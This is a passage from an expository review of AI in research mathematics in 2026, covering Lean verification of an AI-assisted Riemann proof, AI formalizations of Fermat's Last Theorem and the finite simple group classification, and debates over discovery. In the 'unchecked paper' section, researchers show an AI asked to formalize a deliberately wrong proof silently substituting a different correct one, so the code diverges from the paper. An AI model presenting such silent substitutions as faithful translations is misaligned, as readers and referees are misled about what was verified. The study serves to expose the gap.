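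The proof covers only con-leche's source code, so the compiler that turns it into a running program could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two programs use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same fault. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but this would matter only if that proof depended on a kernel bug.

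Con-leche's proof also assumes that a particular set theory is consistent, meaning that its axioms do not contradict one another. This theory consists of the standard axioms plus one stating that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean and this set theory have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

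### How the Riemann proof passed

The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four of Buzzard's questions for the Riemann proof. The statement had been in Mathlib before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. It reads essentially as follows:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
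```

The last line excludes the negative even numbers and the point 1, where the zeta function has no finite value but Lean has to assign a value. The real part, `s.re`, is a real number, so Lean does not round 1/2 down to 0.

The statement would still be wrong if `riemannZeta` were some other function, but Mathlib also contains proofs that rule this out. They show that `riemannZeta` equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and only one function has both properties.

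Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and their builds produced the same exported proof. To check that the proof established the right theorem, volunteers wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both showed that this statement matched the one in the proof.

The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers in different programming languages then accepted the exported proof. The export is plain data, so any malicious code in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with these checks.

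A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the axioms of this set theory shows that the hypothesis is true unless the axioms contradict each other. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation could show that, and the axioms are strong enough to prove the result of that calculation. They would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

Alpöge released hardly any prose with the Riemann proof. Other AI results come with both a paper and Lean code, but Lean does not compare the code with the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why readers can be wrong to assume that Lean has checked the paper. An AI that has to formalize a written proof usually keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem. If the written argument has a mistake, the AI can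 succeed only by finding a different argument.

They tried this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. GPT-6 Astra was supposed to translate this argument into Lean, but instead produced a correct proof using the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof was valid even though the written proof was wrong.

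Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose Lean version has about 230,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an equation and its first m derivatives in terms of m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds for an expression involving pressure and reach them by different methods.

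These differences do not cast doubt on the main result, because Lean verified the blowup using the weaker lemma. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the dispute as one over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but both examples concern steps inside the proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error. They argue that referees still have to check the paper. For instance, a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere cannot rely on Lean's check to establish it.

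They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for all programs. This result concerns the worst case, so it is little help in estimating how often AI mistranslates an ordinary paper. Writing the paper from the Lean code instead would not remove the problem, because someone would still have to check that translation.

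Some papers in OpenAI's October release have a larger gap, because their Lean code does not even state the main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, or 13 percent. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published whatever it had finished.

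### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

AI has also made it much faster to formalize proofs that people already accept. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In August 2026, Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. The platform recorded which theorems depended on which others, so dozens of agents could choose what to prove next and reuse one another's results. It also stored statements and proofs in separate files, which made compiling faster. The agents wrote about six billion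 tokens.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and made occasional comments about priorities. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and this caught several false statements early. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and passed the proof-checking tools comparator and nanoda.

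The theorem follows from the cases where the exponent is 4 or an odd prime. A solution with exponent 15, for example, would give a solution with exponent 3, because a¹⁵ = (a⁵)³. The argument Claude formalized covers primes from 17 upward, and earlier formal proofs cover the smaller exponents.

Buzzard says mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the formalization, since he was already 99.9 percent sure the proof was correct. He considers the formalization important because it shows that AI can formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics.

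### The classification of finite simple groups

Formalizing another famous proof did expose errors. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification theorem, each of them belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

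The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its AI agents formalized the classification in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the literature were minor, such as misprints, but 34 problems were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The formal proof takes a different route, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in an accompanying paper, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

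Buzzard's question about the statement is much harder to answer for the classification than for the Riemann hypothesis. Stating the classification requires defining every group on the list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic ones. The necessary definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

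He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If Axiom had defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. A definition that is too broad would be harder to notice, because it would make the theorem easier to prove.

### Whether to formalize everything now

Some enthusiasts want to formalize all of mathematics as soon as possible. In September 2026, Jared Lichtman launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code" and asked people to imagine the next trillion lines, while Mathlib has 2.5 million.

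The errors in the classification of finite simple groups are a reason to formalize quickly, since other accepted proofs may contain similar mistakes. Formal proofs could also help referees, who cannot keep up with the output of AI. Buzzard hopes formal proofs will show what number theorists are assuming when they cite results that are "known to the experts" but have no published proof. Anthropic says that writing Lean also seems to help Claude discover new proofs, because it can test its ideas as it works. The cost of formalization is also falling. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

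Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also want nearly all mathematics formalized, but they object to the rush. They argue that a formal proof nobody uses has little value. Correctness is only part of the benefit, because people who formalize a subject carefully often find better definitions, generalizations and links to other fields. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." If companies spend millions of dollars on unusable code, they could discourage better work and make it hard for the field to recover.

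Their main example is a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. In February 2026, the startup Math, Inc. used AI to formalize it while another team was already working on a formalization. That team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has similar limitations. It proves several major theorems only in the special cases it needs, and Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

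AI had become better at cleaning up code by November, when Anthropic researchers and Claude cut the Riemann code to less than 0.5% of its original length in five days. This weakens the argument that poorly written code will stay that way, but a short proof may not help prove other theorems.

Some companies now aim for reusable code. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) formalizes a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Its 16 million lines of code form a single library, and each item links to the matching passage in the original. Whether other mathematicians build on the library will be a better test of its reusability than its size.

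Size is also becoming a technical problem. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running independent checkers does not work at that scale. Proposed libraries of over a billion lines would therefore need new methods before their proofs could get the same scrutiny as the Riemann proof.

The objections of Avigad and colleagues are strongest for theorems that nobody doubted. They acknowledge that Lean was important for the Navier–Stokes result, because it left little doubt that the solution was correct, even though they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. If mathematicians waited for a well-designed library before checking new results like this one, they would also have to wait to find out whether the theorems are true.

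## The obstacles listed in 2024 and where each stands now

In December 2024, language models that wrote informal solutions had succeeded mostly on school contest problems. That month, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) described what AI still lacked for research-level work and rated theorem provers on a scale from 0 to 5. Most provers were then at level 3, which meant proving simple theorems in any field. Level 4 meant planning and completing a formalization project alone. Level 5 meant solving problems beyond human ability, which the paper called "categorically out of reach" for existing systems. Less than two years later, AI agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

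| Obstacle | December 2024 | Late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce formal training data | 500 megabytes in a large collection | AI writes millions of lines in days | Removed |
| Autoformalization | Not ready for daily use | Works for long, difficult proofs, but people still check statements | Mostly removed |
| Very long proofs | AI struggled to break large goals into parts | AI completes proofs with hundreds of thousands of lemmas | Removed |
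| New definitions and libraries | Modest success, mostly in simple systems | Huge libraries of uneven quality | Reduced |
| Posing good questions | Worked only in very small domains | Little evidence | Open |
| Building theories | Far off | New connections, but no major new theory | Open |
| Explaining proofs | Rarely measured | Usable drafts, often hard to read | Reduced |
| Recognizing wrong informal proofs | Mixed results | Better, but still unreliable on subtle errors | Reduced |

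### Formal training data

Language models improve when developers enlarge both the model and its training data, but there was very little formal mathematics to train on. Yang and colleagues thought data at the research frontier might always be scarce, because by the time a field has plenty, it may have little left to discover. AlphaProof had generated its own formal data, but it started from about a million contest-style problems, and there is no comparable supply of research problems.

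The shortage of Lean training data mattered less than expected in 2024. OpenAI's unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model that wrote in prose. A model that already reasons well in prose mainly has to learn Lean, and Lean's error messages help it correct its mistakes. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude wrote about five times as much Lean code as Mathlib contains. AI companies have published little about how they trained their latest models, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

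Yang and colleagues also expected AI to make discoveries inside formal systems, because informal proofs would take too much effort to check. In practice, the formal proof often came after the informal one, as it did for Navier–Stokes.

### Autoformalization

In 2024 nobody had a reliable automatic way to tell whether a formal statement meant the same as the informal statement it translated. Yang and colleagues recommended translating in smaller steps, with more feedback from the proof assistant. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem worked in much the same way and kept a shared record of which statements still needed proofs.

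Yang and colleagues placed the ability to correct errors in the source near the top of their scale for autoformalization. Axiom's agents did this when they formalized the classification of finite simple groups and had to work around a faulty published proof.

People still have to check that the final theorem and its definitions are faithful, but they do not have to check the proof. For the classification, the definitions take up about one line in 7,700.

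### Proofs with thousands of steps

Even a small error rate per step makes a long proof likely to contain a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, a proof of 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000 of being entirely correct. If a kernel checks every step and the model retries the ones that fail, the model needs about 10,010 attempts at individual steps, on average, to complete the proof.

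When Rubinstein ran nanoda on the Riemann proof, it accepted all 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other items on which the main theorems depend.

A kernel cannot determine which lemmas a model should aim for, and in 2024 dividing a realistic theorem into manageable parts was still a significant challenge. Models have since become much better at this, even without a kernel. For example, OpenAI's model generated the unit distance proof in one go.

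### New definitions and libraries

A good definition can replace many separate arguments. For example, x can approach 3, approach 3 from the left only, or grow without bound. Each case could be given its own definition of a limit and its own proof that the limit of a sum is the sum of the limits. Filters, which are collections of sets that describe where x is heading, cover all the cases with one definition and one proof. Yang and colleagues put inventing such definitions at the top of their scale for autoformalization.

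AI can now build the library a particular proof needs. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, Mathlib is the Riemann proof's only direct dependency, so the proof's code had to contain everything else it needed, including large parts of modern number theory.

It is less clear whether AI chooses definitions that will help with other proofs, and the drastic shortening of the Riemann code does not show whether it does.

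### Asking good questions

Yang and colleagues distinguished three levels of conjecturing. The easiest is to propose lemmas that would help prove a given theorem, which many provers now do routinely. The next is to propose useful statements in a given field, and the hardest is to propose interesting ones in a new field.

Their main example of the second level was Minimo, a system that starts from a field's axioms. It proposes statements it rates as difficult but provable, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. This made it better at proving theorems it had not seen. But researchers had tested it only in fields with a few dozen axioms, and its progress began to level off within five rounds.

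New statements are easy to generate, but their value is hard to judge. The equation 17 × 23 + 4 = 395 may never have been written down before, but nothing depends on it. Fermat's Last Theorem also concerns a simple equation, yet attempts to prove it drove research for centuries. A system can be rewarded for a proof as soon as a kernel checks it, whereas the value of a question may become clear only after decades of work.

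Machine learning has helped people find conjectures. Ju and Dong describe a project in which researchers trained a simple classifier on geometric data from string theory. They examined which inputs the classifier relied on and used this to formulate a new conjecture, which mathematicians later proved. As in the work on knots, people chose what to compare and turned the pattern into a precise statement.

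The strongest evidence from 2026 is the zeta function result that came out of Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August. Anthropic says Claude was skeptical of the result at first, then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says this showed that AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it."

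Claude recognized that a failed attempt had produced something worthwhile, which is an important research skill. But mathematicians were already trying to raise the bound Claude improved, so Claude did not pose a new question. The case is also a single success that the company chose to publish.

Most major tests of 2026, including First Proof and FrontierMath, supplied the questions. One exception was MathArena's blog-writing experiment, in which the agents chose their own topics. A more direct test would have specialists rate conjectures without knowing whether each came from a person or an AI, and then check years later which ones had led to further work.

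### Developing a theory

The Riemann hypothesis was expected to require new theory. Williams quotes Terence Tao, who explained in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between separate areas.

Alpöge's account of the proof fits the second description better. He and Claude applied an idea from Stepanov's method to automorphic forms. The unit distance proof also combined number theory and geometry. Williams says the Riemann proof is still too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Xie found no major new theory in OpenAI's October papers.

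Training may favor answers over theories. In the 19th century, Évariste Galois studied the symmetries of an equation's solutions to find out which equations could be solved with roots. His work led to group theory, which is now used throughout mathematics and physics. A training system that rewards only a correct answer would give Galois's argument and a thousand-page check of cases the same score.

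This obstacle remains open, but the lack of a major AI-made theory by late 2026 is weak evidence that AI cannot produce one. Most of the relevant results are less than a year old, and mathematicians often need decades to recognize a theory's importance.

### Explaining a proof

The unpublished prose version of the Riemann proof shows that an argument can be correct without being a usable explanation. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". It is 250,000 pages long, so someone reading 300 pages a day would need more than two years to finish.

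AI can produce something more useful when a specialist directs it. For example, Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Lean code uses, so readers can see what they need to learn, but the guide does not prove the central bound.

Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof greatly, probably right away. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it would take years to distill the ideas. Others soon simplified the code greatly, but they have not yet distilled the ideas into a clear explanation.

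Shorter proofs have the same problem on a smaller scale. In First Proof's third round, even ProofCouncil, which solved the most problems correctly, explained some of its correct answers badly. People did much of the simplifying of the unit distance proof and much of the explaining of the Jacobian counterexample. AI has made explanations faster to draft, but a specialist still has to decide what readers need and whether the draft provides it.

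Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text AI wrote and how much of it they understand, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Recognizing a wrong informal proof

In 2024, language models were poor at checking their own work without outside feedback. Yang and colleagues also noted that no good benchmark existed for checking proofs that leave out steps, as nearly all informal proofs do.

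*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, FirstProofGradingBench. It uses the refereed solutions from First Proof's second round but omits those of one system that made many errors in every proof. AI graders may search the web but not GitHub or the First Proof site, and the researchers check which pages the graders visited to make sure they did not find the referees' reports.

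The benchmark measures precision and recall as the number of checks per proof increases. For a grader that looks for wrong proofs, precision is the share of flagged proofs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong proofs that are flagged. Suppose one check has a 40 percent chance of finding a given error and a 10 percent chance of flagging a correct proof. If the grader rejects a proof when any of five independent checks flags it, the grader catches the error 92 percent of the time but also rejects 41 percent of correct proofs.

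False alarms were also Persiflage's concern when AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft proof.

A model should also withhold a proof that is too likely to be wrong. *From Solvers to Research* reports that First Proof's third round penalized wrong proofs but gave zero for correctness to blank answers and to partial results labeled as such. If a fully correct proof earns 1 point and a completely wrong one loses 1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more than 50 percent likely to be correct.

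Siege declined half the problems and was right on 60 percent of the rest, while GPT-6 Astra answered every problem and was right on 70 percent. Declining problems therefore did not make Siege's answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, although there were too few problems for a firm comparison.

Researchers still limit what they ask AI graders to decide. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a test of another system on the same ten problems. A second language model compared the system's results with the published answers but did not review the proofs.

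Autoformalization offers a way around the problem, since a kernel can check whether a theorem is proved. Informal grading still matters for papers that nobody has formalized and for models that learn from graded prose. The sign error behind OpenAI's withdrawn papers shows that even a leading company's own checks can miss a fatal mistake.

### Public and unreleased models

The strongest results came mostly from models or budgets that few mathematicians have. But Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* says that Alpöge found the Jacobian counterexample with Claude Fable 5, which had been publicly available for only a few weeks.

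| Result | Model | Human guidance | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Claude Fable 5, public | A mathematician worked with it | – |
| Nine of ten problems in First Proof's third round | Public models, run by ProofCouncil | None during the test | $1,888 |
| Unit distance conjecture | Unreleased OpenAI model | None reported for the mathematics | – |
| Typical paper in the October release | Unreleased OpenAI model | One prompt | Roughly $100 to $1,000 |
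| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Unreleased OpenAI model | Non-specialists directed the agents | Several million dollars |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | A mathematician worked with it for about six weeks | – |

Public models have improved quickly on short research problems. They solved two of ten in the organizers' tests for First Proof's first round, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten in the third, although the problems and rules changed in between. Models still rarely solve harder problems, such as the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

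It is unclear whether computing power on the scale of the Navier–Stokes project could have replaced Alpöge's expertise in the Riemann proof, or whether he could have succeeded with the models available to everyone else.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In March 2025 Daniel Litt made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt staked $750 against $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that matched those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. At those odds, Litt would break even on average if AI had a 25 percent chance of success.

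Litt conceded in August 2026, after an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems. He thought AI had not yet met the terms but would very soon. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function appeared two months later.

Forecasts about the Millennium problems were also too slow. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems. The question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, is stricter because the AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof. Williams reports the forecasts by Tao and by superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

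| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, November 2025 | 60 percent chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Median date of December 2035 for an independent solution in a journal | OpenAI's proof came in September 2026, but the question also requires journal publication |
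| Tao, 2026 | An AI-assisted Riemann proof might come in 2050 | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 10 percent chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

These misses are not equally serious. Events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so the superforecasters' estimate could have been reasonable. Tao was speculating about a date, not giving a probability. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, which partly explains why the site's forecast for a Riemann proof was still 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement.

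The examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the forecasts that were badly wrong. Some claims instead overstated what AI had done, such as the October 2025 announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Other forecasts were right, such as Tao's remark, a day before OpenAI's announcement, that a Navier–Stokes proof looked feasible soon.

Still, several of the misses seem to share causes. One was the assumption that AI would need the same abilities as a human mathematician. In a July 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), Litt listed long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and lack of training data among the obstacles to high-quality research by AI. He later told Be Giant that models had acquired some missing abilities faster than he expected and did not need others. The models still lacked many human skills, but their superhuman strengths, such as vast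 knowledge, could make up for this.

Forecasters also had little access to the most relevant evidence, because companies were testing unreleased models and the public saw mainly finished results and failed attempts. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* stated that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a fair description of Claude's result, which did not lead to the later proof, but it was little guide to what another approach might achieve. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035, although Alpöge and Claude were within days of finishing.

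This record is a reason to distrust confident claims that AI will take decades to pose good questions or develop theories. But it does not show that these abilities will arrive as quickly as the proofs did, because the failed forecasts were about problems with a clear test of success. Nobody has found an equally clear test for a good question or a useful theory.

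## The dispute over what counts as mathematical discovery

Mathematicians have no clear test for discovery. When Lean has verified a proof, there is little doubt that it is correct, but people still disagree about what kind of achievement it is, often because they apply different tests.

### Five tests and one proof

Arguments about AI results usually turn on novelty, difficulty, significance, autonomy or understanding. The table applies all five to the Riemann proof.

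| Test | Question | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Did anyone have a proof before? | No |
| Difficulty | Had capable people tried and failed? | Yes, since 1859 |
| Significance | Does other mathematics depend on it? | Yes, thousands of published results assumed it |
| Autonomy | Did the AI work without human guidance? | No, Alpöge chose the direction, though Claude supplied key ideas |
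| Understanding | Do people now know why it is true? | Hardly, because readers still rely on Lean for the central bound |

The proof ranks among the great discoveries in mathematics by novelty, difficulty and significance, but someone who judges it by understanding can reply that people have learned little more than that the hypothesis is true.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), launched in September by mathematicians worried about AI companies, put understanding and accountability first. On the day of the announcement, AHM (2026) wrote that nobody could reasonably claim "to be responsible for, or even to understand" the proof. It also wrote that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but volunteers certified it with several independent programs the next day.

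Some of the tests are hard to apply. Difficulty depends on who is trying to solve the problem. In First Proof's second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved a problem at a cost of $11 that had taken two mathematicians four to five months. Autonomy matters for measuring what AI can do, but the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would be just as valid if Alpöge had found it by hand. Futurism quotes OpenAI's claim that the unit distance result was the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". The claim covers autonomy, difficulty and significance, but not understanding.

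### The four color theorem

Mathematicians had a similar dispute 50 years ago. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any flat map in which neighboring countries must have different colors. If this were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colors. That map could not contain a country with only three neighbors, because one could remove that country, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back in a color that none of its neighbors has.

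Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map that needed five colors would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to show that this smallest map could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colors.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. The computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem has too many cases for anyone to check by hand, so people who believe the theorem rely partly on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof". He imagined Martian mathematicians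 who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, and asked how an appeal to a computer differs from that.

Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveyability helps people tell whether they have a proof but is not part of what makes something a proof. Long human proofs are also hard to survey, and Axiom's AI agents found a faulty proof in the classification of finite simple groups.

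Lean weakens Tymoczko's comparison, because anyone can rerun a formal proof with checkers written by different people, whereas Simon's followers had only his word. But trust in the checkers still rests partly on experience, as the kernel bug of July 2026 showed. So Tymoczko was right that belief in such a theorem is partly empirical, but this is a weak reason to doubt a proof that has passed several independent checks.

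In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Coq, now called Rocq. The proof settled whether the theorem was correct, but still relied on a long list of cases and gave no short explanation of why four colors are enough.

### Thurston's view of proof

The Fields medalist William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the four color controversy reflected people's desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought the right question about mathematicians was how they advance human understanding of mathematics.

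Thurston drew on his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers like the pages of a book. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, and some advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that many good questions remained, but that his papers had been too hard for outsiders to follow and his colleagues had wanted understanding more than finished theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time giving others the tools to join in.

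### Answers and solutions

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, use a similar idea to argue that AI has not really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp, explain and use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could find a very complicated logical proof without first having such ideas, but AI can.

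In their view, a solution must be both logical and intelligible, so OpenAI has supplied an answer but perhaps not a solution. They quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which wanted a proof for Navier–Stokes because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". They object equally to insight without rigor, citing, for example, a 1993 complaint about Thurston himself that a major insight with incomplete proofs could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding.

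Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, so a formally verified machine proof gives them more to build on. If mathematics is partly about finding out what is true, whether or not people understand it, then a correct proof of an open problem is a discovery no matter who or what found it. Nguyen compares solving famous problems to determining longitude, which once took great skill but which GPS now does for everyone, a convenience nobody regrets.

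An answer alone can help even someone who wanted to find it themselves. Coda Story reports that Claude took less than 30 minutes to solve a problem that had stumped Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg. Messerschmidt was disconcerted, but also relieved to be able to leave a dead end.

The GPS comparison has a limit, though. GPS gives a navigator the ship's position, which is all the old methods could provide. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would let number theorists use its consequences, but it would not cover the wider families of functions for which mathematicians expect the same to hold. Someone would have to understand the method to extend the proof to those functions, or get an AI to do the work.

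De Toffoli and Duede's distinction between answers and solutions also describes what people have made of a result more than what the AI achieved. The Jacobian counterexample was hard to make sense of when Alpöge announced it, but a day later Tao had explained most of it. Under this distinction, an answer had become a solution even though the map was the same.

### How an answer can harm a field

Tao worries about results that nobody turns into a usable explanation. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, he used that problem as his example. The answer would have little direct use, because people who simulate fluids, such as weather forecasters, already know from experience how far to trust their methods. The problem was valuable as a source of new mathematics, and Tao feared that a largely AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose.

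Thurston's experience with foliations shows that this can happen even when the theorems are correct and a person proved them. Similar complaints about AI have begun to appear. According to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026), Hugo Duminil-Copin made this complaint about his own field after the October release and warned that such releases could discourage young scholars.

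The unit distance proof had the opposite effect, since mathematicians could read it and soon used its technique elsewhere. An AI proof can therefore lead to new work in a subject if it is short enough to read. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are much harder to understand, and it will take years to see whether mathematicians leave those subjects.

Tao gave a more hopeful talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, according to The Decoder. He said a shortage of proofs could give way to an overload, and mathematicians would then have to decide which results matter and how to present them. He compared the situation to the crisis of the early 20th century, when paradoxes forced mathematicians to rebuild the foundations of their subject, which made it stronger.

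### The Fields medalists' letter

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published an open letter. Within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures. Tao (2026) gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and regrets that there was no time to consult more widely. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before the letter.

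The letter's signatories say that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Companies use famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians treat solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which the community then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories say that rushed announcements skip this process and often fail to cite earlier work, and that AI's ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. They think AI could speed up real study, but say the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

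Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that the letter treats one attitude to mathematics as the right one. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding to solve problems. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

Gowers does accept that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove that the difference between two consecutive cubes is never a cube, a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6, or 3!. He found that taking differences n times in the sequence of nth powers always gives n!. He never proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but when he later studied difference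 sequences, he understood them much better.

Other critics said that mathematicians had themselves neglected understanding. In *Proofs and Prompts*, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan writes that universities have long judged people by their publication lists, so it is strange to blame machines for producing theorems efficiently. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the letter about the companies but says that mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with great care either. These replies suggest that universities could fix part of the problem by changing what they reward, though they do not refute the letter's claims about AI companies.

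### Explanations and bigger questions

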